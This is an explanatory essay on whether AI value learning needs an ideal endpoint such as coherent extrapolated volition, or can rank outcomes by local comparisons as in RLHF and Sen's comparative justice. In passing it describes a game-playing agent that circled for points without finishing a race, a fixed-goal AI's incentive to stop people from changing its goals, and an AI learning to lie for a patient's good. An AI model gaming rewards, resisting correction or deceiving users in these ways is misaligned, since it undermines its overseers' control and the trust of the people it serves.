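# Must value learning specify an ideal endpoint to rank outcomes, or can local comparisons suffice?

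## What value learning is, and what "ideal endpoint" and "local comparison" mean

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices, ratings and statements, instead of writing those values into the system by hand. AI safety researchers took it up because writing values by hand easily goes wrong. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with points as its reward. The program found a place where it could drive in circles collecting points, and it never finished the race. The researchers had used points as a stand-in for racing well, and a poor stand-in for human welfare would do much more harm.

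A system that acts on people's values must be able to rank two outcomes as better and worse. Some people think this requires an ideal to measure against or aim at, such as what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Others think judgements of better and worse between alternatives are enough. The dispute is hard to follow because "ideal" and "local" each have several meanings, and a person can sensibly accept one meaning and reject another.

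### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a value learner has to get right depends on its task. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the system learns what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to pursue that person's aims after their death or, if humanity vanished tomorrow, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. It may take steps that the person would never have thought of. At the narrow end, the system learns that someone wants to schedule an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. At most, it corrects mistakes that the user would recognise as mistakes.

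Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the ambitious end more precisely, as a way to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system, leaving aside how to produce it. The idea is to infer a utility function from human behaviour and have the system maximise it. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible course of events a number, higher for better. Because the task is only to define the behaviour, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including how a person would react in any simulated situation, complete with fake memories of the life that led there. But the definition has to hold for any outcome and at any level of capability. A system with the right utility function could make the world better than people would have made it on their own, whereas a system that imitates people can at best match them.

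Christiano points out that the ambitious learner needs answers even where people are unsure or contradict themselves, for example on how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. It also needs them on matters far from anyone's experience, such as which creatures count morally and what to do with technologies nobody has foreseen. He doubts that "what I want" refers to a single thing in many of these cases. A reader of Shah's essay raised the related objection that the simulations, by giving someone different life experiences, may produce a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to give up on ambitious value learning and on every other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility.

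Narrow value learning looks much more manageable, but it may not settle the harder question of what a machine's long-term plans should aim for. This matters because sufficiently capable machines will make better long-term plans than humans do. Christiano raises this worry himself, but thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears to. For instance, a system could learn that its user wants to remain in effective control of it, and could keep asking questions as circumstances change. People could then put off the ambitious question without leaving it to the machine.

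Researchers still pursue both narrow and ambitious aims under the name "AI alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three meanings of the term: doing reliably what users ask, avoiding harmful effects on society, and keeping very capable systems from pursuing ends that people do not want. The first is close to narrow value learning, and the third is where people usually see a need for ambitious value learning. Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable but also more competent, which is unwelcome to anyone who fears a competent system with the wrong goals.

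### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The best-known working method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how engineers start with a language model that can already answer questions and then follow four steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer says to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy and suggests one quick run-through.
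2. A person reads both answers and picks the better one.
3. From many such verdicts the engineers fit a reward model. This is a second model, usually a modified copy of the first, which gives any answer a single score, and the fitting pushes up the scores of the answers that people preferred.
4. The engineers train the first model against the reward model. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

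A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives one reason to ask for comparisons: the people who supply the data do not have to write perfect answers themselves. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives another, that pairs help with the inconsistency of the reward values. Nobody describes a perfect answer in any of the four steps, yet the method produces useful assistants.

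This is real but limited support for the view that comparisons are enough. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly contributes style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so its success belongs near the narrow end of Christiano's spectrum. RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows a language model's first, general stage, and AI systems supply some of the feedback that people once gave. Moreover, the reward model turns the comparisons into a score for any text, including kinds of text that no rater has seen, and Lambert calls that score at best a proxy for what people want.

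### Ideal outcomes and idealised judges

An AI system might advise a city council on three transport plans. The bus plan adds lanes and more frequent services to the city's existing network. The tram plan builds a new line across the river. The car-free plan closes the centre to private cars and rebuilds its streets. The system has to learn from the residents what would make one plan better than another.

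A value-learning system might look for an ideal outcome, a description of the best state of the world. Here that could be a city in which everyone gets to work within twenty minutes, the air is clean and nobody dies on the roads. Or it might look for an idealised judge, a person or group as they would be with more knowledge, time and reflection. Here that could be the residents as they would be if they had studied the traffic forecasts, lived for a year under each plan and talked it over with their neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on an idealised judge, since the AI would act on what humanity would want under idealised reflection, where those wishes agree. People use "endpoint" for both the ideal outcome and the conclusion an idealised judge would reach.

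Someone can want an idealized judge without a picture of the perfect outcome, or the reverse. A city councillor might see no use in picturing the perfect city, yet hold that the right plan is the one residents would choose if they were well informed. A master planner might work from such a picture and care little about what residents would come to think. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen takes a position like the councillor's in *Reason and Justice* (2016). He denies that choosing well requires a picture of the perfectly just society, but he keeps a role for Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined onlooker whose viewpoint helps people see past their own. Sen's judge is much less demanding than Yudkowsky's, because Sen does not expect everyone who tries this exercise to reach the same verdict.

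An ideal can also serve as either a benchmark or a target. The council could use it as a benchmark to measure how far each plan falls short of clean air, short journeys and no road deaths, or as a target for long-term change, to judge which plan puts the city on the way there. These two uses can lead to different choices. Suppose the bus plan would come closest to the ideal over the next ten years, but its new lanes would take up the only bridge that could carry a tram, and the city cannot reach the ideal without trams. The council will choose the buses if it uses the ideal only as a benchmark for the next decade, but if it uses the ideal as a target, it has a reason to build the tram line and accept ten worse years.

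An ideal can serve as a standard for comparing options or as a goal to reach, and using it in one way doesn't commit anyone to using it in the other. A council can measure every plan against zero road deaths without believing that the city will ever get there. An idealised judge, such as a well-informed resident, can also serve in either role. The council could use the standard by asking the AI system to estimate what well-informed residents would say, or it could pursue the goal by spending money to inform the actual residents.

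### Three meanings of "local"

People who say that local comparisons suffice may only mean that we should judge alternatives two at a time. In such a pairwise comparison, the alternatives can differ by any amount. The council can compare the bus plan with the car-free plan, or the car-free plan with a city that has moved all its traffic underground.

A stricter version, which is the proper sense of "local comparison", allows only comparisons between alternatives that are close to each other or to the present situation. The council would compare the bus plan with today's network, or with the same plan plus one more route. This is attractive because residents know what it is like to wait five minutes less for a bus, while most of them would have to guess how a car-free centre would change their lives.

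"Local" can also describe the judge. Someone may want to rely on the judgments of people as they are, with their current knowledge and opinions, rather than as they would be after study and reflection. This restricts whose judgments count, but not what they compare.

Someone can hold some of these commitments without the others. A transport economist might compare any two plans, however different, as long as the raters have read the forecasts. She accepts pairs but rejects both the restriction to near neighbours and the reliance on people as they are. A cautious mayor who changes one street at a time, and calls a citizens' panel with expert briefings before each change, stays with near neighbours but wants better judges than the public as it stands. A pollster who asks residents to rate the whole car-free plan out of ten relies on people as they are, but uses neither pairs nor near neighbours.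 Evidence that residents misjudge traffic would weaken the pollster's results but do little damage to the economist's, because her raters have read the forecasts.

RLHF is hard to classify. People compare two answers at a time, and the answers are often fairly similar because the same model wrote both in reply to the same request. It is less clear whether RLHF relies on people as they are. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the comparisons behind the most popular models, and he lists as an open question whether these workers follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values. To the extent that they follow the instructions, the data record a company's view of a good answer.

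### A ranking does not need a top

Ranking outcomes does not logically require a best outcome. Suppose that an extra year of healthy life is always better, with everything else equal and no upper limit. Then 81 years is better than 80, and 1,001 is better than 1,000. This ranking is complete because any two lengths of life can be compared, but no length is best because there is always a longer, better one.

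The example depends on there being no limit. A complete and consistent ranking of a finite list always has at least one option at the top, so the council will find a best plan, or a tie for best, if it can rank all three. But the best of three plans is a long way from an ideal outcome, and the council finds it by comparing the plans, so it can't have needed to know the best plan beforehand.

A ranking can also lack a best option because it is partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked. The council might conclude that the bus and tram plans are both better than the car-free plan, but be unable to say that either is at least as good as the other. Sen calls options like these two "maximal", meaning that no available option is better, and argues that the council could reasonably pick either.

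Conversely, knowing the best outcome does not by itself put the others in order. Suppose the AI system is certain that the tram plan is the best of the three, but the council then finds that it cannot afford trams. Knowing that trams are best does not help the council choose between buses and a car-free centre. With ten plans and no ties, knowing which one is best leaves 362,880 possible orderings of the other nine.

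Filling the gap by picking whatever most resembles the best option can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the ideal city has no car parks because nobody there drives. If the council demolished the park-and-ride at the edge of town, the city would look more like the ideal in that one respect, but the commuters who now park there might well drive into the centre instead.

The same gap appears in Shah's reply to readers who doubted that people have a "true utility function". In principle, he said, one could rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best one, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. This procedure begins with a ranking, so it cannot explain where the ranking comes from. Many utility functions also share the same best sequence. One of them gives that sequence a 1 and every other sequence a 0, so a system that maximised it but could not achieve the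 best sequence would have no reason to prefer a near miss to a catastrophe. Shah adds that missing the target might still leave us only very slightly worse off, but to count on that, we would need a function that also ranked the runners-up roughly correctly.

Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes Sen's claim that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for guiding choices. His logic holds for ideal outcomes, but it doesn't follow that comparisons need no standard. Sen often points out that we can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the highest. According to a critical essay in La Vie des idées (2010), this works because everyone already knows the measure, height, whereas the choice of measure is part of what people disagree about in questions of justice.

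The example of healthy years also has a built-in measure, which the council's problem lacks. The council's members have to weigh journey times, cost, road deaths and quiet streets against one another, and they still need a way to do so if they give up the picture of a perfect city. Someone who rejects ideal outcomes may therefore still want an idealised judge to decide what the weights should be.

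## The case for an idealised target: coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for an idealised judge is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) put it forward as the task to give an AI far more capable than any human. He introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would do what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and "extrapolating" his volition means working out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

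The step is so small here that most people would say Fred wants box B. CEV applies the same step to everyone at once and to much harder questions.

### How the procedure works

The AI extrapolates the wishes of all living humans, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky defends this choice in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital. He would leave out animals and the dead. If nearly everyone would want to protect animals after thinking it through, an AI following living humans' extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway, whereas a mistaken decision to count animals' preferences could be hard to reverse. Living people can also object to the project, and giving each of them an equal share is a simple rule to agree on. A reader who commented on the article was not convinced that equal shares is the obvious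 rule. Others could argue for weighting people by their current influence, or for counting everyone who has ever lived. The builders have to pick a rule before they have any extrapolated wishes to consult.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky describes CEV as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In the later, more demanding version, people would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments and know themselves perfectly.

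Suppose the town with the three transport plans had a hundred residents and an AI that could extrapolate each resident's volition. CEV is meant for humanity as a whole, so this is only a simplified, small-scale example. Today 60 residents want the bus plan, 25 want the tram and 15 want the car-free centre. The AI would do roughly the following.

1. It adds knowledge. The bus plan would send diesel buses past the primary school, and the fumes would give some children asthma. Few residents know this, but if they did, 95 of them would strongly oppose the route.
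2. It adds thinking time. With another week to consider the problem, most residents would notice that the buses could use the next street.
3. It asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. One resident opposes the tram and says he is worried about the cost. In fact he dislikes the people across the river, although he believes that nobody should act on a grudge. The AI works out what he would want without the grudge.
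4. It estimates how the residents would change one another's minds, since people do not form their views alone.

The AI then has to decide how far to trust the results, and Yudkowsky names three things that should make it hesitate. "Spread" is the AI's uncertainty about what someone would want. One resident's view of the tram might depend on whether she takes a job across the river, which the AI cannot predict. "Muddle" is contradiction among a person's own wishes, as when someone would complain about the noise if the cars stayed and about the walk if they went. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It is short for the residents, who would accept the point about the fumes at once, and longer for the man with the grudge, who might need a long conversation. It would be very long if the residents would come to love crooked streets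 after a thousand years of reflection, for reasons nobody today could follow.

In this example, the AI would keep the buses away from the school because the agreement is broad, strong and easy to explain. If the residents remained split between the tram and the car-free centre, it would leave that choice to them. It would not rebuild the town with crooked streets, though it might stop someone from straightening the ones already there. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He also wants it to consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, settled one held by 10%. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem open, ask a programmer or shut down safely.

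Yudkowsky loosened these limits before publishing the paper because he decided that strict rules about agreement might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first version of the procedure. He left the rules in the text but reclassified them as possible features of a good future, which the AI's initial instructions might or might not include. The Arbital article keeps the basic restriction that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips (a stock example of a goal nobody wants an AI to have) if their wishes agreed on that, but would leave pizza toppings alone if they disagreed. If their wishes seemed to agree on nothing at all, Yudkowsky thinks the builders would probably have chosen a silly way to extrapolate them.

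### What kind of ideal CEV is

CEV specifies a judge (humanity as it would be after the extrapolation) and a procedure for finding out what that judge would want. It does not describe the best world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach "indirect normativity". The builders give the AI a way to find out what is valuable because they do not trust themselves to write the answer down. Yudkowsky sees CEV as a way to ask people what solution they want, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. If on reflection they would rather not have an AI act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI should replace itself with something they do want, or shut down.

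Idealising the judge avoids Sen's main objection to ideal outcomes, because an idealised judge can compare the other options as well as name the best one. A council that could not afford trams could ask how residents would compare buses with a car-free centre if they were well informed. Such residents would also have no reason to favour a plan just because it looked more like the ideal city.

Defenders of CEV still have to explain why more knowledge and reflection make a person's verdict authoritative. CEV also yields only a partial ranking. The AI in the example learns that the route past the school is worse than the next street, but not whether the tram is better than the car-free centre. Anyone who wants an ideal that ranks every pair of outcomes will get one from CEV only if people's extrapolated wishes agree very widely, and philosophers dispute whether reflection would bring those wishes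 together.

### Present wishes contain mistakes and contradictions

The simplest argument for extrapolation is that people's present wishes often rest on errors. Someone who asks for the orange juice in the fridge does not want it if it is poisoned. Contradictory wishes are harder to handle, because there may be no missing fact that would resolve them. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines someone who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Each choice is clear, but together they leave no topping that the person prefers to both of the others. He notes that psychologists have produced such circular preferences in many experiments.

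An AI could ask what this person would want after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depended heavily on how the AI explained this, Yudkowsky would fall back on simpler kinds of help. The AI could offer all three toppings, work out which one the person would enjoy most, or let them choose and make sure nothing is poisoned. These suggestions are sensible, but they weaken the argument a little because none of them needs an idealised version of the person.

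Studies of news feeds give some idea of how far people's choices depart from what they endorse. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predict both preferences from a person's reactions to other posts. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and were then recommended one of ten articles they had not seen. One group got the article the model predicted they would most want to read, another got the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a control group got one at random.

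The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. When the recommendation matched their actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% when it matched their ideal ones. They also enjoyed the "actual" recommendation more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Those with the "ideal" article felt better off afterwards (3.91 against 3.20), felt they had spent their time better (4.26 against 3.87), and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model a story about a paternity scandal.

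This is good evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people endorse, at least for news. But each participant read only one article and reported its benefits straight afterwards. Someone who says they would ideally read about personal finance may also feel obliged to say it did them good. The enjoyment scores also went in the opposite direction, and the data don't show whether enjoyment or feeling better off should count for more.

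Later work supports the same conclusion but shows that stated ideals are hard to use. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they built a feed for an imaginary user, they found it more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and its sources were more reliable. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said and did, so the study does not show how common the gap is. Participants also had to trade accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, and did so differently depending on the imaginary user's social circumstances. *Compass* (2026), a paper on fitting feeds to what users say they want, describes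 newer systems that let people set sliders or explain their wishes in ordinary language, but its literature review lists communicating those wishes accurately as an unsolved problem.

For CEV, the biggest limitation of these studies is how little they extrapolate. People have the same knowledge and opinions when they say what they would ideally read as when they click on the scandal. The studies support an AI that gives people's considered wishes more weight than their impulses, but they provide very little evidence about what the same people would want after the much larger changes that CEV involves.

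### Choices that nobody has compared

A very capable AI would face choices that nobody has thought about. Yudkowsky turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI, and asks what Fred's volition would be about programming one. Fred has no opinion on this, and to form one he would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Modern people are in a similar position on some questions, such as whether an adult who could rewrite their own mind should be free to become a six-year-old again.

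A few general principles would not fill the gap. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, so an AI given only ten of them would sacrifice the rest whenever that served the ten. It might, for example, take away people's liberty to keep them safe. CEV instead starts from the way people form and revise their views and runs that process forward, so in principle it can produce an answer to a question no one has considered.

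Fred's present wishes offer somewhat more guidance than the example suggests. Yudkowsky points out that Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip. People's present wishes can therefore rule out some very unfamiliar outcomes. However, the more unfamiliar a choice is, the further the AI has to extrapolate, and the 2004 rules let it do little except prevent harm when it relies on a distant extrapolation. CEV may therefore offer the weakest guidance on the choices that make an idealised judge look necessary.

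### The danger of fixing today's mistakes

An AI that maximises a fixed utility function has a reason to stop people from changing it, because with a new function it would do less of what it now scores highly. Its builders' moral mistakes could then last as long as the AI does. Yudkowsky suggests that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. In the Arbital article he imagines ancient Greeks programming an AI to promote glorious deaths in battle. People today probably hold some views that will look as bad to their descendants.

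Simply letting values change is not a solution, because not every change is an improvement. An AI can't settle the matter by predicting what people will think in a thousand years, because its own actions would affect the answer. Without its help, people might by then have altered their brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent, mindless bliss. Yudkowsky therefore looks for kinds of change that people already regard as improvements, such as changing one's mind after learning a fact or hearing a good argument. The Greeks could have accepted that standard without knowing where it would lead.

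Yudkowsky thinks CEV could also help people who disagree today. Suppose two scientists have estimates of an electron's mass that differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise, but both could accept one that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people with opposing moral views might agree on CEV as long as nobody knows the result yet. The comparison is imperfect because electrons have a mass for the scientists to find, whereas Yudkowsky considers it unlikely that everyone's moral questions have the same answers built into them.

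The lock-in argument is strong against writing today's verdicts into an AI that no one can correct. It is much weaker against a system that keeps consulting people as their views change, as Christiano hopes a narrow value learner could. CEV also has a smaller lock-in problem. The builders choose the first version of the procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that different first versions might settle into different final ones. He does not mind, as long as the world ends up a nice place to live. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what makes a world nice to live in.

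### A standard for correcting values

In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen discusses a more abstract argument about what it takes to learn a value at all. Learning requires some measure of error, which means comparing how the learner is doing with how it should be doing. The program AlphaZero, for example, began with only the rules of chess and came to value its queen more than its knights because games usually go better with the queen on the board. It would still give up the queen to win. Winning is AlphaZero's final value, the thing it pursues for its own sake, and it did not learn that value. If some further signal had led the program to revise its pursuit of winning, its real final value would have been whatever that signal measured. Judging one final value against another therefore seems to need a further standard.

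A system that learns from comparisons faces this problem. Suppose the council's AI has learned that residents care more about short journeys than about quiet streets. To detect that this is a mistake, it needs something to check it against. New comparisons might contradict the old ones, but the AI would still need a reason to give the new ones more weight.

Petersen finds part of an answer in Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI weights many possible utility functions by how likely each is to be the one in the envelope. As it learns more, its beliefs about the goal change, but the goal stays the same. CEV fits this pattern, with humanity's extrapolated wishes in place of the values in the envelope.

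Human goals are less tidy, because nobody has written them down in a letter. Petersen illustrates this with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's simplified version, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks people worry over such choices because they believe some weights are better for them than others, though they don't yet know which.

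His own standard is coherence. A person adjusts their aims and beliefs until they fit together as well as possible, treating all of them as open to revision. He compares this to planning the tables at a wedding, where moving one guest may mean moving several others. An AI could start with many simple values, such as signs of happiness and aversions to violence, and look for the more complex value that makes the best sense of them. He admits that nobody knows the right mixture of simple values, and that with a superintelligence we might get only one attempt.

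Petersen's argument shows that a value learner needs some standard beyond the verdicts it has collected so far. It doesn't show that the standard must be an ideal outcome or humanity's opinion after long reflection, since coherence requires neither. Petersen does expect that seeking coherence among human moral judgements would lead to something closely related to CEV, but the AI would get there by revising judgements it already had. CEV faces the same problem one level up, since something has to make one way of extrapolating people better than another. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should extrapolate people the way they would wish it to. This lets the procedure correct itself, though its first corrections depend on whatever the builders started with.

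### Why Yudkowsky would not build it first

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for the first very capable AI. He reserves it for builders who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets. The AI would have to act on its own on an open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. Its goal would also be partly about itself, because it could rewrite the extrapolation procedure based on the procedure's results. And an instruction like "extrapolate a person" depends on so many value judgements that the AI would first have to learn what its builders meant by it. If general AI is twenty years away or less, he thinks it wiser for the first one to perform a relatively simple task that removes the immediate danger. Everyone on the project could agree to attempt CEV later, with a second AI.

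One of Yudkowsky's mistakes shows how much could go wrong. When discussing how to combine people's wishes, he referred to a scheme of Bostrom's in which representatives of different views negotiate. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in the original scheme, if the negotiations fail, each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 99% of people want a good world, which is worth 1 to them, and 1% sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, which is worth −100 to the others. For the majority, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. A future worth 0 to them would be slightly better, so they would gain by handing everything to the 1% in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and added that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

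It is also unclear who should check the result. If the ancient Greeks had looked at what CEV produced and found no glorious deaths in it, they might have cancelled it. If they had refused to look, an undetected error might have killed everyone. Yudkowsky suggests that one person could look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Even he does not treat humanity's extrapolated verdict as final. He worries that most people might, even after reflection, support a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. For that case he proposes a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote rejects the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If a second vote rejects that too, the AI shuts down.

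### A floor that builders can check now

CEV gives little practical help to people training AI systems today. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, keep an idealised target but add requirements that developers can already test. They argue that people's aggregated preferences are the wrong thing to learn from. People say they want accurate and honest AI systems, but when they rate answers they tend to reward the ones that agree with them. Local norms can be worse. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties was never justifiable. An AI that adapted to such views could help its users arrange bribes.

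Their alternative is a "floor" that applies everywhere. The AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not breach these limits to get a better result. For example, exaggerating a treatment's benefits might persuade a patient to keep taking it, so an AI that cared only about outcomes could learn to lie for the patient's own good. Under the floor, it can choose what to emphasise but cannot say something it believes to be false. If no useful answer stays within the limits, it should refuse.

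Kazeev and Phan object that CEV makes everything depend on what people would want. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly lies, an AI following CEV would tell those lies. They also point out that CEV already needs accuracy and competence, because working out what people would want if they knew more requires getting the facts right. Developers can test accuracy against forecasting records today, but they can't test a claim about humanity's extrapolated wishes.

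Critics might say that the floor is the product of a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from within a tradition, but reply that each requirement can be checked against something other than popularity. The reply is convincing for accuracy, which can be checked against reality. It is less convincing for lawfulness. They measure lawfulness by how predictably and impartially officials apply the rules, and a government can apply a cruel law in just that way. They say that an AI need not carry out every lawful request, but deciding which ones to refuse requires moral judgements that the measure does not supply. Competence raises a similar difficulty because someone has to decide which results count as success, and they leave that to the user's goals. Their paper is a workshop position paper and reports no test of a system trained this way.

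Even a perfect floor would leave most choices open. All three transport plans could be lawful, honestly described and competently designed, and the council would still have to choose between them. Kazeev and Phan treat disagreements such as growth against conservation as legitimate trade-offs, and say an AI should present the range of reasonable views on them.

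## The case for comparing alternatives without an ideal

The council still has to choose between its three transport plans, and Amartya Sen thinks people can make such choices without knowing what a perfect city would be like. He developed the argument in a 2006 article and in his 2009 book *The Idea of Justice*. A lecture of the same name, which he gave while writing the book, contains the main steps (Sen, 2008). Sen's subject is social justice, but most of his reasoning applies to any ranking of outcomes.

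### Why Sen thinks an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient

Sen calls a theory of justice "transcendental" if its main task is to identify a perfectly just society. He objects that such a theory sorts societies into just and unjust ones but gives us no way to rank the unjust ones. At the time of the lecture, more than 40 million Americans had no medical insurance. Sen compares the United States as it was then with the same country after everyone has gained insurance and nothing else has improved. Neither country is perfectly just, so the theory classes both as unjust, but we can hardly think them equally unjust.

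The eighteenth-century campaign against slavery is a similar case. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft wanted to abolish slavery even though abolition would have left most other injustices in place. A theory that described only the perfectly just society would have given them little support unless they tackled those other injustices at the same time.

An ideal is therefore not sufficient for comparing alternatives. openDemocracy gives the example of someone who thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the most perfect picture in the world. We still don't know whether they would rank a Picasso above a Van Gogh.

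Sen also argues that an ideal is not necessary for comparing alternatives. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without first identifying the perfect painting, and knowing that Everest is higher than both Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley doesn't help determine which of those two is higher. In Sen's view, two alternatives can generally be compared without bringing in a third.

Sen gave the lecture in memory of Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who launched the United Nations' Human Development Reports. Ul Haq never wrote a theory of justice, and he disliked talking about philosophy. He looked for ways to reduce poverty and deprivation, and Sen thinks this was a sound approach to justice. Ending widespread hunger or illiteracy could make a society more just even if it remained far from perfect.

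Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen departs from ideal theory in two ways. Sen claims to do without a theory of the ideal, and he does not pursue an ideal in action. These correspond to two uses of an ideal, as a benchmark and as a target. The examples of the paintings and the mountains concern benchmarks, so they don't show that a society can do without a long-term target. Without one, a series of improvements might lead it to a dead end.

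One can also accept Sen's practical advice without accepting his logic. The essay on Crooked Timber rejects his claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees that theorists should spend less time on them and more on changes that would make societies more just. It agrees partly because it accepts his description of what political philosophers currently do.

### What Sen still needs

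The insurance example is easy because Sen keeps everything else the same. One country has all but one of the other's problems, so nobody has to weigh a gain against a loss. The council's choice is harder because the tram would cut journey times for people across the river but raise taxes for everyone, and residents disagree about whether the shorter journeys are worth the higher taxes.

Sen expects people to test their views in these disagreements against Adam Smith's impartial spectator, not just assert them. A resident who would never use the tram could ask how the plan looks to someone who doesn't yet know which side of the river they will live on. This might change her mind about the taxes without teaching her anything about the perfect city.

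Sen rejects the ideal outcome but not every idealised judge, so people who want AI systems to learn from comparisons can't use his argument against CEV on its own. They could add that ordinary people can try Sen's exercise and report what they think, whereas everyone would have to trust an AI about the results of Yudkowsky's extrapolation.

### Could "better" mean "closer to the ideal"?

Sen's opponents can accept everything he says about mountains and still deny that justice works the same way, because some comparisons require a reference point. In a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, one contestant is better than another if he looks more like Chaplin, so a judge who had never seen Chaplin couldn't rank them. Similarly, to find out which of two mountains is nearer to Everest, we have to know where Everest is.

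Perhaps "more just" is like "more like Chaplin". In the philosopher Jacob Barrett's formulation, one society is more just than another if and only if it deviates less from the ideal along some dimension that matters fundamentally to justice. If *I* is the ideal and *d* is the distance from it, then *x* is better than *y* exactly when *d*(*x*, *I*) is smaller than *d*(*y*, *I*). *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) brings this view into the debate about AI.

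The view that ranking outcomes requires an ideal could mean any of three things. One is that people cannot tell which of two societies is more just unless they know the ideal. Philosophers call this epistemic priority, and it is easy to refute, because people can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without having a theory of the perfect society.

Few defenders of ideals hold that view, however, and John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the usual target of these arguments, did not. He expected people to move back and forth between their judgements about particular cases and their general principles, revising each in light of the other until they fit together. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point, so an account of the ideal that could not explain it would have to be abandoned.

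A more serious claim, called explanatory priority, is that one society is more just than another because it is closer to the ideal, whether or not anyone knows it. People could tell hot water from cold long before physicists discovered that the difference comes from the motion of molecules. Similarly, people might recognise that a society without slavery is better even if the full explanation refers to an ideal that nobody has described.

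The remaining claim, methodological priority, is that we should work out the ideal first in order to make progress on comparisons. Defenders usually infer this from explanatory priority. Easy cases like slavery need no theory, but when people disagree about a hard case, they need to know what makes one alternative better. If the answer is closeness to the ideal, they need to know what the ideal is. Some philosophers resist this inference because they think people make more moral progress by reasoning from case to case than by looking for general principles.

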